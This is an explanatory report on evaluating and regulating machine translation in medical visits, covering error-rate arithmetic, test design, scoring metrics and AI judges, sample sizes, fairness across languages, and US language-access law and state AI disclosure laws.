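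Treating the app's errors and the interpreter's as equally severe may also favor the app. Feinberg and colleagues found that Google Translate's distortions sometimes conveyed the opposite of what the doctor meant. But their study included too few interpreter errors to show whether the app's errors or the interpreter's were worse on average.

Although its inputs include guesses, the formula shows what each safeguard can do. Limiting the app to simple topics makes errors less severe, and keeping conversations short reduces the number of segments. Teach-back lowers the chance that an error is missed. Having a phone interpreter on call reduces the harm of waiting, which weakens the case for using the app.

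### From one segment to a whole conversation

An error rate per segment can make a tool sound safer than it is over a whole visit. If each segment has the same chance p of an error and errors fall independently, the chance that a segment is free of errors is 1 − p. The chance that all n segments are free of errors is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 14 segments, the interpreters' error rate of 4.8% gives about a 50% chance of at least one clinically significant error, and the app's rate of 33.3% gives a 99.7% chance. In Spanish, the app's rate of 14.3% gives an 88% chance. The Spanish interpreter made no errors in 14 segments, so the measured rate gives a zero chance, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%, which would give a 97% chance. If people catch half of all errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error is 29% for the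 interpreters as a group and 92% for the app.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. Each interpreter in the study handled 14 segments, about as many as in the imagined conversation, and two of the six made a clinically significant error. That is 33%, compared with the 50% that the formula predicts, because one person made three of the four errors. Clustering like this concentrates the same average number of errors in fewer visits. The app made at least one clinically significant error in every language.

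The formula also treats one error the same as seven, and for a long visit it gives nearly the same result for good and bad tools. The 20 hospital consultations in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* averaged 122.5 exchanges. Over that many segments, even the interpreters' error rate would give a 99.7% chance of at least one error, the same chance that the app's rate gives over 14 segments.

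Error rates measured on long segments do not apply to short exchanges. If errors fall evenly across words, an app that fails on a third of Feinberg's 78.5-word segments would fail on only about 5% of ten-word exchanges. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same app as 95% accurate, and a hospital with a 5% limit might approve it. Any limit therefore has to include a segment length.

### What a margin of 0.2 or 0.3 allows

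The Seattle team accepted a shortfall of up to 0.2 points on a five-point scale for written translations, and Singh and colleagues accepted up to 0.30 for LingualAI. Singh and colleagues justify their margin partly by a common rule of thumb that treats half a standard deviation, a measure of spread, as the smallest difference that matters. Scores on such scales typically have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points. They also cite similar margins in earlier studies and the agreement of bilingual clinician-evaluators that a shift of 0.30 would begin to alter clinical confidence without changing the literal meaning.

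None of these reasons connects the margin to patient harm. The rule of thumb allows a bigger shortfall when scores vary more. The actual standard deviation for clarity was 0.86, which would justify a margin of 0.43. The clinicians' view suggests a smaller margin than the one it was used to support, because if confidence begins to suffer at 0.30, the margin should be below 0.30.

The result depends largely on the choice of margin. The table applies three margins to the published confidence limits for LingualAI's 12 qualities. The widest margin, 0.5, is the one the emergency medicine conference study used for written instructions.

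| Margin | Qualities that pass, out of 12 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | Terminology |
| 0.30 | 3 | Terminology, meaning, completeness |
| 0.50 | 5 | Terminology, meaning, completeness, vocabulary, grammar |

Singh and colleagues did their own check at a margin of 0.20, using two of the three scenarios, and again only terminology passed. Their main claim, that the app preserves meaning about as well as a certified interpreter, therefore depends on which defensible margin is used.

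Even a strict margin can hide dangerous errors because, as with LingualAI's score for meaning, an occasional line that drops from 5 to 1 barely moves an average. If a machine matched the interpreter on all other lines, such drops would have to occur on 7.5% of lines, or about one in 13, to put its average 0.30 below the interpreter's. A margin of 0.2 would allow them on one line in 20. The actual limits are somewhat lower because the whole confidence interval has to fit inside the margin. Better wording elsewhere can also offset a dangerous error, since scoring one point higher than the interpreter on four lines would make up for one line that fell from 5 to 1.

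Serious errors should be reported separately because an average score can hide them. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives average scores for each language and system, along with the share of sentences that had a critical error and the share that were usable. Its lowest score covers both incomprehensible sentences and errors that could affect health or safety. For medical use, those should be separate categories, because incomprehensible sentences are much easier to notice.

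Percentages of acceptable translations have the same weakness as averages. Haynes reports that the vendor Jaide, using interpreters' feedback, rated more than 99% of its Spanish discharge summaries at Children's Hospital Los Angeles "medically acceptable." Interpreters there correct each draft before a family sees it. Without that step, the hospital would need to know what was wrong with the rest.

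### Whether one threshold is fair to every language

An error rate averaged across languages mostly reflects the language with the most users. Suppose 90% of a clinic's app users speak Spanish and 10% speak Burmese, and the app makes clinically significant errors in 14% of Spanish segments and 57% of Burmese segments, the rates Feinberg and colleagues measured. The clinic's overall rate would be about 19%. With a limit of 20%, the clinic would approve the app for everyone, even though more than half of the Burmese segments contained such errors. Roat therefore tells hospitals to ask for accuracy figures for each language.

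Accuracy can also vary within a language. In the Toronto test, Google Translate worked well with formal Arabic but poorly with regional varieties, so a tool that passes a test in "Arabic" might still translate poorly for a patient from Morocco. Roat also wants hospitals to find out which regional dialects their patients speak.

Requiring the app to match local interpreters creates a different kind of unfairness. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for each language, still assuming that there are 14 segments and that people catch half the errors. The last column shows how harmful a delay would have to be for the app to be the better choice.

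| Language | Uncaught errors, app | Uncaught errors, interpreter | Break-even harm of delay, in uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Vietnamese | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Amharic | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Arabic | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Swahili | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Burmese | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The app seems easier to justify in Amharic than in Spanish, even though it made twice as many errors in Amharic, because the Amharic interpreter made errors too. Judging the app against the interpreter would therefore set the lowest standard for machines where patients have the weakest interpreters. These numbers are imprecise, since judging one segment differently would change the last column by half a point, but the problem would remain with better data.

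Using the same fixed limit for every language avoids this, and it makes sense because a wrong dose is as dangerous to a Burmese speaker as to a Spanish speaker. But the app would probably pass first in Spanish, so Spanish speakers would get instant help while others kept waiting. Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* that care could become "more efficient and more unequal at the same time." Kokorelias and colleagues see the opposite risk, that approving AI for everyone by default could shift communication errors onto patients who already face barriers to care.

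A looser limit for rarer languages would make access more equal, but it would accept a higher rate of dangerous errors for some patients than for others. That is hard to defend as a general policy. It can be reasonable in an emergency, when the alternative is no communication, but the decision should then depend on the emergency and the lack of an interpreter, not on the patient's language alone. A Burmese speaker with a routine appointment should get the same protection as a Spanish speaker.

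The same limit is therefore fair only if hospitals provide something better where the app fails. If a hospital can pay for a phone interpreter for only one of two otherwise identical visits, the interpreter would do more good for the Burmese speaker, preventing about four uncaught errors, compared with one for the Spanish speaker, by the figures above. Hospitals may now do the reverse, since in the surgical records described earlier, Spanish and Chinese speakers were more likely than speakers of other languages to see an interpreter early in their stay. Using an app for low-risk Spanish conversations could help pay for interpreters in rarer languages, but only if the hospital spends the savings that way.

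## How to design a test of a medical translation system

To apply any of these standards, a hospital needs a reliable error rate for a particular tool in a particular language, and few hospitals have one. Most published tests of speech translation were too small or too scripted to provide it. A hospital could get a better estimate by basing a test on its own patient visits. Most of the steps below also apply to written translation.

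### Recordings that sound like the clinic

The best test material is recordings of real visits, including what patients and relatives say. Feinberg and colleagues selected excerpts that contained medical terms. Choosing segments at random from whole visits would also include asides where a patient mentions an allergy or a second medicine.

The app should process the original audio. If a researcher rereads the words into a phone, the test loses the accents, overlapping talk, noise and switches between languages that Briva-Iglesias lists as features of real multilingual care. Playing each recording twice, once as it is and once with another conversation mixed in, would show how many errors the added noise causes.

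A test should cover translation both into and out of the patient's language, because a good score in one direction is weak evidence of a good score in the other. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten systems on film and television dialogue in four languages. Bengali was easy to translate into but the hardest to translate from, and Arabic showed the reverse.

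The test should cover the languages and dialects that the clinic's patients speak. Registration records or a short survey would identify these better than interpreter bookings, which leave out patients who never got an interpreter. Each language also needs its own full sample, because a sample in proportion to patient numbers might contain hundreds of Spanish segments and a handful of Burmese ones.

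Recordings cannot show how people recover from a bad translation, so the test needs a second stage in which actors and clinicians who are new to the app use it in simulated visits. Haznitrama and Oh found that replayed conversations scored close to live ones between simulated users. However, their test used only text, so no one had to repeat misheard words.

### Comparators

Qualified interpreters should interpret the same material as the system, with several per language so that the result does not depend on one person's skill. Bilingual employees and relatives should interpret it too, since they are often the real alternative to machine translation. Actors can play the patients without risk to anyone, which matters because clinic staff in the California study objected to assigning patients to untrained interpreters.

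The comparison should also include visits without any language help. These produce no translation to score, but researchers can list the facts that the patient and clinician should learn from each other, such as an allergy, a dose and the reasons to come back, and ask both what they learned. They can then compare the share of facts learned with an interpreter, a relative, an app or gestures alone.

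*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) measured how often medical advice from AI systems could cause severe harm if a doctor followed it. The rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. A translation app could likewise compare badly with an interpreter and still be safer than no communication, so both comparisons matter.

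### Raters and the severity scale

Raters should compare the original with the translation in the patient's own language. They can judge meaning from transcripts, because a synthetic voice would reveal which translations came from the machine. Other raters can judge whether the audio is clear. Asking all the raters at the end to guess which translations came from the machine would show whether the blinding worked.

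Each segment needs at least two raters, because people miss errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human evaluator found only 47% of the errors marked in a reference set of translations, and 65% of the severe ones. Two raters who each found 65% of severe errors independently would together find 88% (1 − 0.35²). The real figure would be lower, since subtle errors are hard for both raters to find. Some of the evaluator's misses also reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, because more than half of the errors the evaluator marked were not in the reference set.

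Translators can mark and explain each error, and clinicians can then grade how much it could affect care. The clinicians should also see some segments in which the translators found no errors; Feinberg's clinician did not see any such segments. For languages with few qualified evaluators, *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* suggests combining error marking by available bilingual reviewers with the judgments of end users or subject experts who speak the language.

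The team should write down the severity scale before anyone sees a translation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI models grade how important clinical details were. Without written criteria, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, kappa was 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models and more details.

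The team also needs a rule for when raters disagree. The NOHARM study counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a grade. This prevents one overcautious rater from deciding the result, but it also lowers the count of severe errors.

Test results can depend heavily on how many poor ratings it takes to send a translation for review. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reviewed DeepL's English translations of the same 30 German radiology reports. If one poor rating was enough, 18 of the 30 reports needed review, but if two were required, only 8 did. The radiologists hardly agreed on scores from 1 to 5 (an alpha of 0.08, where 0 is chance), but their corrected versions were very similar, partly because they were all editing the same draft. Still, asking raters to correct a translation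 shows exactly what they thought was wrong, which a score alone does not.

### What each scoring method can detect

| Method | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human error annotation (MQM) | The original and the translation, phrase by phrase | Errors that raters overlook |
| Back-translation | The original and a version translated back into English | Errors that the second translation repairs or hides |
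| BLEU | Words and phrases in the translation and in a reference translation | A wrong dose in a sentence that otherwise matches |
| COMET | The original, the translation and a reference, using a trained model | Rare, serious errors in fluent text |
| AI judge | The original and the translation, using a language model | Omissions and many smaller errors |

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each wrong phrase and give it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, terminology or style (*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, 2025). Adding up the penalty points separately for accuracy and fluency keeps a clumsy but correct translation from looking as bad as a smooth but wrong one. Annotators in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) also marked the matching words in the original where they could. This matters for omissions,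 which leave no words to mark in the translation.

BLEU can score a dangerous translation higher than a safe one. Suppose the reference translation is "Take medication twice daily." The correct paraphrase "Take medicine two times each day" shares only one word with it, while "Take medication once daily" shares three of its four words but halves the daily dose.

COMET handles paraphrases better, but programs of its kind can still miss small errors in wording. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, cites a test in which a strong quality estimation model missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites. In a 2021 contest to detect critical errors in English-to-German translation, the best system's correlation with the right answers was only 0.55.

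Seibold and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could pick out the radiology reports that needed review. They measured how often a report that needed review scored worse than one that did not, where chance is 50%. Under the one-rating rule, every method scored between 51% and 65%, none significantly better than chance. Under the two-rating rule, two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, reached 79% and 77%, while the conventional metrics still did poorly. Thirty reports are too few for precise estimates. Most translations in the full study were good or excellent, so an average score would have hidden errors such as the translation of a German term for increased sclerosis (hardening of tissue) as "multiple sclerosis."

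Automatic metrics also become less informative as translations improve. Haznitrama and Oh had an AI model check each translation against about 16 yes-or-no criteria on meaning, tone and politeness. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations, 10% to 12% of those that each metric ranked in its best quarter met at most 60% of the criteria, while 62% to 70% of those in the worst quarter met at least 90%. Some of the failures concerned politeness rather than safety, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was grading its own translations. In the same study, the metrics were better at separating very bad translations from adequate ones, so they are useful for rejecting a bad system with little effort but not for approving a good one.

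AI judges that list errors are closer to human annotators, but they find fewer errors than the annotators do. In *Beyond Prompts*, a judge called GEMBA-MQM found 20% of the errors that annotators marked and 40% of the severe ones.

### Five automatic checks in eight languages

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* tests how well automatic scoring can assess translations without human raters. Four models from late 2025 translated 22 patient education documents on vaccines and cancer from English into Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. The models completed all but two of the 704 translations, and content filters probably blocked those two. The researchers ran five checks on the translations, with later checks meant to make up for weaknesses in earlier ones.

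1. The same model translated each document back into English, and a program called LaBSE scored how similar the two English versions were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The models averaged between 0.92 (Gemini 3 Pro) and 0.99 (Claude Opus 4.5).
2. COMET and other metrics compared the output with professional translations. All four models scored about 0.87 on COMET.
3. A different model did the back-translation, in case models are good at decoding their own mistakes. The average score hardly changed (0.949 instead of 0.950).
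4. LaBSE compared the four models' translations with one another. The average similarity was 0.946.
5. The researchers counted English medical terms left in the translations, because leftover English would inflate the back-translation score. Tagalog versions kept 68% of the terms and Haitian Creole versions 24%, but in the two languages combined, translations with more English did not score higher.

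The back-translation scores for well-resourced and lower-resource languages did not differ significantly (p = 0.066), and the paper concludes that the models preserve medical meaning in both, but its own figures give reasons for caution. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 on the same test, below Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The models may have been better than the professionals, but the score may also reward wording that stays close to the English. COMET scores were lower for lower-resource languages, averaging 0.837 compared with 0.879 for well-resourced ones.

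The fifth check is also weaker than it looks because it pools two languages with opposite patterns. Translations with more English scored lower in Haitian Creole but slightly higher in Tagalog, the language where this suspicion is most plausible, although the Tagalog link could be chance (p = 0.079). Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text may make some of the same ones.

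No bilingual person read the translations, and the paper warns that its scores could miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that became "take." It says its data cannot justify relaxing human review. It tested only translation out of English. The results suggest that newer models may have improved in Haitian Creole, where ChatGPT made many clinically significant errors in 2024, but only raters who read the language could show whether the dangerous errors are gone.

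### Looking for what is missing

Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, so a reviewer who checked only the advice given would have missed most of them. The benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do, so the researchers could count both the bad advice a system gave and the good advice it left out.

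The 80% figure does not apply to translation, because an AI adviser has to think of every useful action, while a translator only has to render what someone said. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. The lesson about method is still relevant, because a fluent translation looks complete even when it leaves out the rash warning. Omissions were also the most common error among the human interpreters in the clinic recordings.

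AI judges are especially bad at spotting missing facts. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error and had eight designs of AI judge score them. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% (guessing would give 50%) when a fact was missing.

Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Listing the facts in the conversation first and then checking the note for each one helped, but the better of the two methods that did this still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6% of the clean ones. Omissions may be easier to catch in a translation than in a note that summarizes a whole visit, because a translation should follow the original sentence by sentence.

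NOHARM's grader similarly checked each answer against the physicians' list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). In a translation test, clinicians could list every dose, negation, warning and time in each segment beforehand, and raters could then tick off those the translation preserved. Deliberately removing a few facts from some translations would show how many omissions the raters miss.

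### How many segments a test needs

A clean result from a small test proves little. If a system makes no errors in n independent segments, the highest true error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 segments this gives 19%. The figure of 23% given earlier for the Spanish interpreter comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. Turning the formula around gives the number of clean segments needed to show that the error rate is below p:

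n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 segments with no errors. With one error, it needs 473 segments, and with two, 628. A system needs a true error rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.5%, it would translate 299 segments without an error only 22% of the time (0.995^299), and at 0.1%, 74% of the time.

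Comparing a machine with an interpreter takes far more material. Let M be the machine's true error rate, H the interpreter's, and d the noninferiority margin. The number of segments for each is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [M(1 − M) + H(1 − H)] ÷ (d − (M − H))²

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, in which a machine that is worse by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that a machine whose true error rate is M has an 80% chance of passing. If both error rates are 5% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.095 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,470.

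| Machine's true error rate | Interpreter's true error rate | Margin | Segments per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 points | 235 |
| 5% | 5% | 2 points | 1,470 |
| 5% | 5% | 1 point | 5,900 |
| 6% | 5% | 2 points | 6,400 |
| 4% | 5% | 2 points | 590 |

The last two rows show that the number of segments needed depends heavily on the machine's real quality. If the machine is one point worse than the interpreter, the test needs more than four times as many segments to show that the machine is within two points.

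Feinberg and colleagues had 84 segments per arm. At a 5% error rate, that is enough only for a margin of about 8 points. A 2-point margin would require about 1,470 segments per arm, which is about 12 hours of speech if the segments are as long as theirs. Each language needs its own sample.

The test can need fewer segments if the machine and the interpreter translate the same ones. The part of the formula in square brackets then becomes the share of segments on which exactly one of them makes an error. If each has an error rate of 5% and both make an error on 2% of segments, that share is 6%, and the test needs about 930 segments instead of 1,470.

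### Segments that are not independent

These formulas assume that each segment is a separate piece of evidence, but segments from one visit share a speaker, a topic and a room. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of segments from each visit and r is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated. If a team takes 50 segments per visit and r is 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the required sample rises from 1,470 segments to about 2,900, taken from 58 visits. With 10 segments per visit, the team needs only about 1,730 segments, but from 173 visits. The choice depends on whether recording visits or scoring segments is more expensive.

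The same correction applies when a test uses the same sentences in several languages. Feinberg and colleagues used 14 sentences in six languages, which gave 84 segments. If r were 0.2, those would count as only 42 independent segments. Martos and colleagues calculated that they needed 148 sections and took them from 34 sets of instructions, about four per set. With the same r, their 148 sections would count as about 89 independent ones.

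The analysis also has to account for repeated measurements. Singh and colleagues used a mixed-effects model that gave each line of dialogue its own baseline, so that repeated ratings of a hard line did not count as independent evidence. Raters also need their own baselines, because some are stricter than others. A simpler method is to recalculate the result thousands of times from random selections of whole visits, much as the NOHARM team did with whole cases.

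Registering the main measures and the analysis in advance prevents disputes like the one over whether clarity was a primary measure for LingualAI. Hibbs and colleagues, for example, publicly registered the analysis plan for their study of the Bengali cancer booklet.

### From accuracy to understanding and health

Briva-Iglesias criticizes evaluations that judge the translated text but neglect whether patients understand it and act correctly. The London study by Hibbs and colleagues shows that measuring this is valuable but difficult. They had no earlier data from which to calculate a sample size, and their main test was too hard for most readers. Test designers could avoid these problems by first trying the questions on a few dozen people and rewriting those that nearly everyone gets right or wrong.

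A trial would need about 385 people per group to detect a rise in understanding from 50% to 60%, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The London study, with about 60 people per group, was likely to detect only a difference of roughly 25 points or more. Researchers can also test actions directly, for example by asking a parent to measure out the child's dose.

Showing that a translation system affects patients' health requires a trial in real care. An ethical trial could include only visits in which no interpreter is available within a set time, and randomly assign clinics or shifts to use the system or their usual alternative. Staff could still call an interpreter at any point, and how often they did so would be a useful result.

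Yin and colleagues found that about 6% of hospitalized children suffered preventable harm after the change in ward rounds. At that rate, a trial would need about 1,740 patients per group to rule out an increase of 2 percentage points, before any correction for similarities among patients in the same clinic. A smaller trial could measure events more directly linked to the conversation, such as wrong doses, missed allergies and return visits within three days.

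### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested, and the tester may not know which version that was. DeepL does not give a fixed public version number with each request, so Seibold and colleagues recorded the date, January 27, 2026, and how they connected to the service. A hospital should also record the device, the app's settings and the languages selected.

A change to the instructions a developer gives a model also counts as an update. Haznitrama and Oh gave seven systems the same difficult dialogues with different instructions. The systems met 36% of the criteria when the instructions only asked for a translation, and 51% when the instructions included details of the setting, the purpose and the two cultures. A vendor could therefore change an app's accuracy without changing the model.

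After an update, the hospital can run the same recordings through the app and rescore only the translations that changed. Some models give different wording each time, so it helps to run the old version several times before the update to measure this variation. Raters should score old and new translations mixed together, without knowing which is which, because their standards may drift between tests. If the old error rate was 5%, about 340 segments per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, before any correction for including several segments from the same visit.

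The hospital should keep some of its recordings private. Two models trained on the public cases of the NOHARM benchmark scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. If a system scores much higher on public recordings than on private ones, that is a sign it has learned the public ones.

One failed test should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic ban. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail a test of 299 new segments about a quarter of the time if one error counted as failure. If the hospital repeated the test every month with new recordings, the system would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year.

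## Laws and hospital rules for using machine translation with patients

In the United States, federal law requires hospitals to offer patients with limited English proficiency a qualified human interpreter, no matter how accurate the hospital's translation app is. The law is much less clear about how staff may use an app while they wait for the interpreter, or after the patient has declined one.

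### The federal rule, clause by clause

The main rule is 45 CFR 92.201, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. It covers health programs that receive federal money, which make up virtually the whole American health system, according to *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current version in 2024.

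| Clause | What it requires | How it bears on a translation app |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Reasonable steps to give each person with LEP meaningful access, companions included | A parent with LEP is covered even if the child who is the patient speaks English |
| (b) | Language help that is free, accurate, timely and private, and leaves decisions to the patient | "Accurate" comes with no error rate |
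| (c)(1) | The offer of a qualified interpreter | An app cannot take the place of the offer |
| (c)(2) | A qualified translator for written translation | Staff cannot simply print an app's output |
| (c)(3) | Human review of machine translation when the stakes or the language demand it | The wording fits documents better than speech |
| (d) | HHS weighs how important the communication was and how well the hospital's written procedures worked | A written policy on apps can help or hurt a hospital under investigation |
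| (e) | No reliance on relatives, children or unqualified staff, with narrow exceptions | Software does not appear in the clause |
| (f), (g) | Clear pictures and sound, without lags, from remote interpreters | The standards apply only to human interpreters |
| (h) | Patients may refuse language help | The clause leaves open whether staff may then use an app |

The duty in (c)(1) does not depend on the patient asking. That matters because many patients don't know they can ask for an interpreter.

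Under the rule, a qualified interpreter must follow interpreter ethics and be able to interpret "without changes, omissions, or additions" while keeping the speaker's tone. The ethics requirement almost certainly excludes software. The accuracy requirement must refer to what an interpreter is able to do, not to error-free performance, because trained interpreters also make errors in ordinary visits. It therefore does not give hospitals a legal accuracy standard for an app.

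The rule's technical standards for remote interpreting apply to human interpreters but not to translation apps. A phone interpreter's line, for example, must be free of lags and irregular pauses. LingualAI's delays of nearly ten seconds would fail that standard.

### Whether the review clause covers speech

Under 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most discharge instructions would meet all three conditions.

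The clause requiring a translator's review is much harder to apply to a conversation than to written text. It refers to "underlying text" and "source documents or materials," and the translator it assigns to the review is qualified in written language. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces the rule, described machine translation as "text based" in a December 2024 letter to health organizations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. Youdelman and de Kervor, of the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, read the clause as covering speech-based translation too.

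Section 92.4 of the regulation defines machine translation as text-based, sometimes with an option for audio input or output, which partly supports both sides. The definition fits an app that turns speech into text, translates the text and reads the result aloud. A model that translates speech directly into speech may fall outside it. Two apps that seem the same to patients could therefore have different legal status.

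Both readings of the clause have awkward results. If it covers speech, a translator has to review each critical sentence, and a translator who is present for that could interpret instead, so the clause would in effect ban apps from important conversations. If it covers only text, a hospital must have someone check "take one tablet twice a day" on a printed sheet but not when a phone app plays it aloud.

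The dispute matters less for routine visits, because the hospital has to offer an interpreter under either reading. It matters most when no interpreter is available or the patient has declined one.

### Emergencies and refusals

The rule's emergency exception covers human interpreters, not machine translation. Staff may rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, only while they look for a qualified interpreter, and only if someone's safety or welfare is under imminent threat and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The qualified interpreter who arrives must then confirm or add to what the first person conveyed.

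OCR applied similar reasoning to software in its letter. It gave the example of an emergency medical technician who must urgently treat a patient and has no other language help. Using machine translation while someone finds an interpreter "may be reasonable," but a qualified human translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. A spoken exchange is hard to check unless the app has saved it. For low-stakes material that needs no review, OCR advised warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

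The letter is nonbinding guidance. It is also hard to reconcile with OCR's description of machine translation as text-based, since a technician at a crash scene is more likely to talk into a phone than to type. HHS withdrew several OCR documents in January 2026, but its *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) does not list the language letter.

Outside emergencies, an adult companion may interpret only if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the companion out of the room. The companion must agree, staff must document the arrangement, and it must be appropriate in the circumstances. These conditions protect a patient whose husband insists on speaking for her, for example. The rule also bars staff from using an unqualified bilingual receptionist as an interpreter. It has no similar ban on translation apps,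 but the duties to offer an interpreter and to provide accurate help still apply when staff use an app.

A patient can refuse an interpreter under (h), but the refusal is meaningful only if the patient understood the offer. If an app mistranslates the offer, staff may record a refusal that never happened. Playing a recording of the offer, made by a person in the patient's language, would avoid this. The clause does not prohibit a doctor from bringing in an interpreter for the doctor's own benefit, which can be necessary when the diagnosis depends on the patient's history.

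### Changes in federal policy

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making English the official language of the United States. *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), a memo from the Attorney General, told agencies how to carry it out. The memo encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" with people who speak limited English, to save money. It also announced the withdrawal of older guidance on language access and the suspension of LEP.gov, the government's website on the subject.

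The memo does not change what hospitals must do, because it is addressed to federal agencies and its recommendations apply only where the law allows. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* adds that an executive order cannot overturn a statute such as the Affordable Care Act, and an agency memo cannot rewrite a regulation. Later events support this reading. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed that the rest remains in force. In June 2026, HHS also said that OCR would keep enforcing the rule's protections against national-origin discrimination, which cover language access.

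The Justice Department memo's legal argument may matter more in the long run than its advice on AI. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in federally funded programs. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that failing to provide language help could violate it. The department argues that later rulings limit Title VI to intentional discrimination, and that language is not the same as national origin. On that view, providing services only in English violates Title VI only if the policy is a pretext for excluding people of a particular origin. The department acknowledges that some courts have seen a much closer connection between language and national origin.

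HHS adopted part of this argument in July 2026, when it removed liability for disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. A hospital's failure to ever arrange interpreters would usually be an example. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI, but the change does not extend to other laws. Section 92.201 therefore remains in force, though with less legal support.

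The Section 1557 rule could also change faster than the National Health Law Program suggests. The group said that agencies must revise regulations through public notice and comment, but HHS issued the Title VI rule without public notice or comment. HHS also plans to propose a new rule on Section 1557. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* expects the proposal to concern sex discrimination, though HHS had not yet published the text.

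MGMA, a trade association whose member practices include more than 350,000 physicians, also wants changes. It supports language services in general but complained to HHS in June 2025 that the language access provisions were ambiguous. The dispute over whether the review clause covers spoken translation shows that the complaint has some merit. But a clearer rule could just as easily be stricter, for example by stating that the clause does cover it.

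### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

States have mostly regulated whether patients are told about AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. The message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In audio messages, the notice must come at both the start and the end. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

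It is unclear whether translating a doctor's own words counts as generating a message, because the doctor chose the content but the software produced every word the patient heard. The review exemption is also hard to apply, because a doctor who speaks only English can check the transcript but not the Vietnamese, and a professional translator who can check the Vietnamese may not count as a health care provider. Giving the notice every time is the cautious choice and takes a few seconds.

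The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is worded more broadly. It calls for disclosure when an AI system is used in relation to a health care service or treatment. Patients should get the notice by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A translation app used during an examination seems to fit that description, regardless of who generated the words. Neither law sets an accuracy standard, so a patient who has received the notice may still get a wrong dose because of a translation error.

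California also considered a wider language access bill, AB 1242, which covered state agencies rather than hospitals. It would have required the state's health agency to appoint a language access director and the agency's departments to write language access plans. A committee held the bill in August 2026, shortly before the legislative session ended, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025).

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

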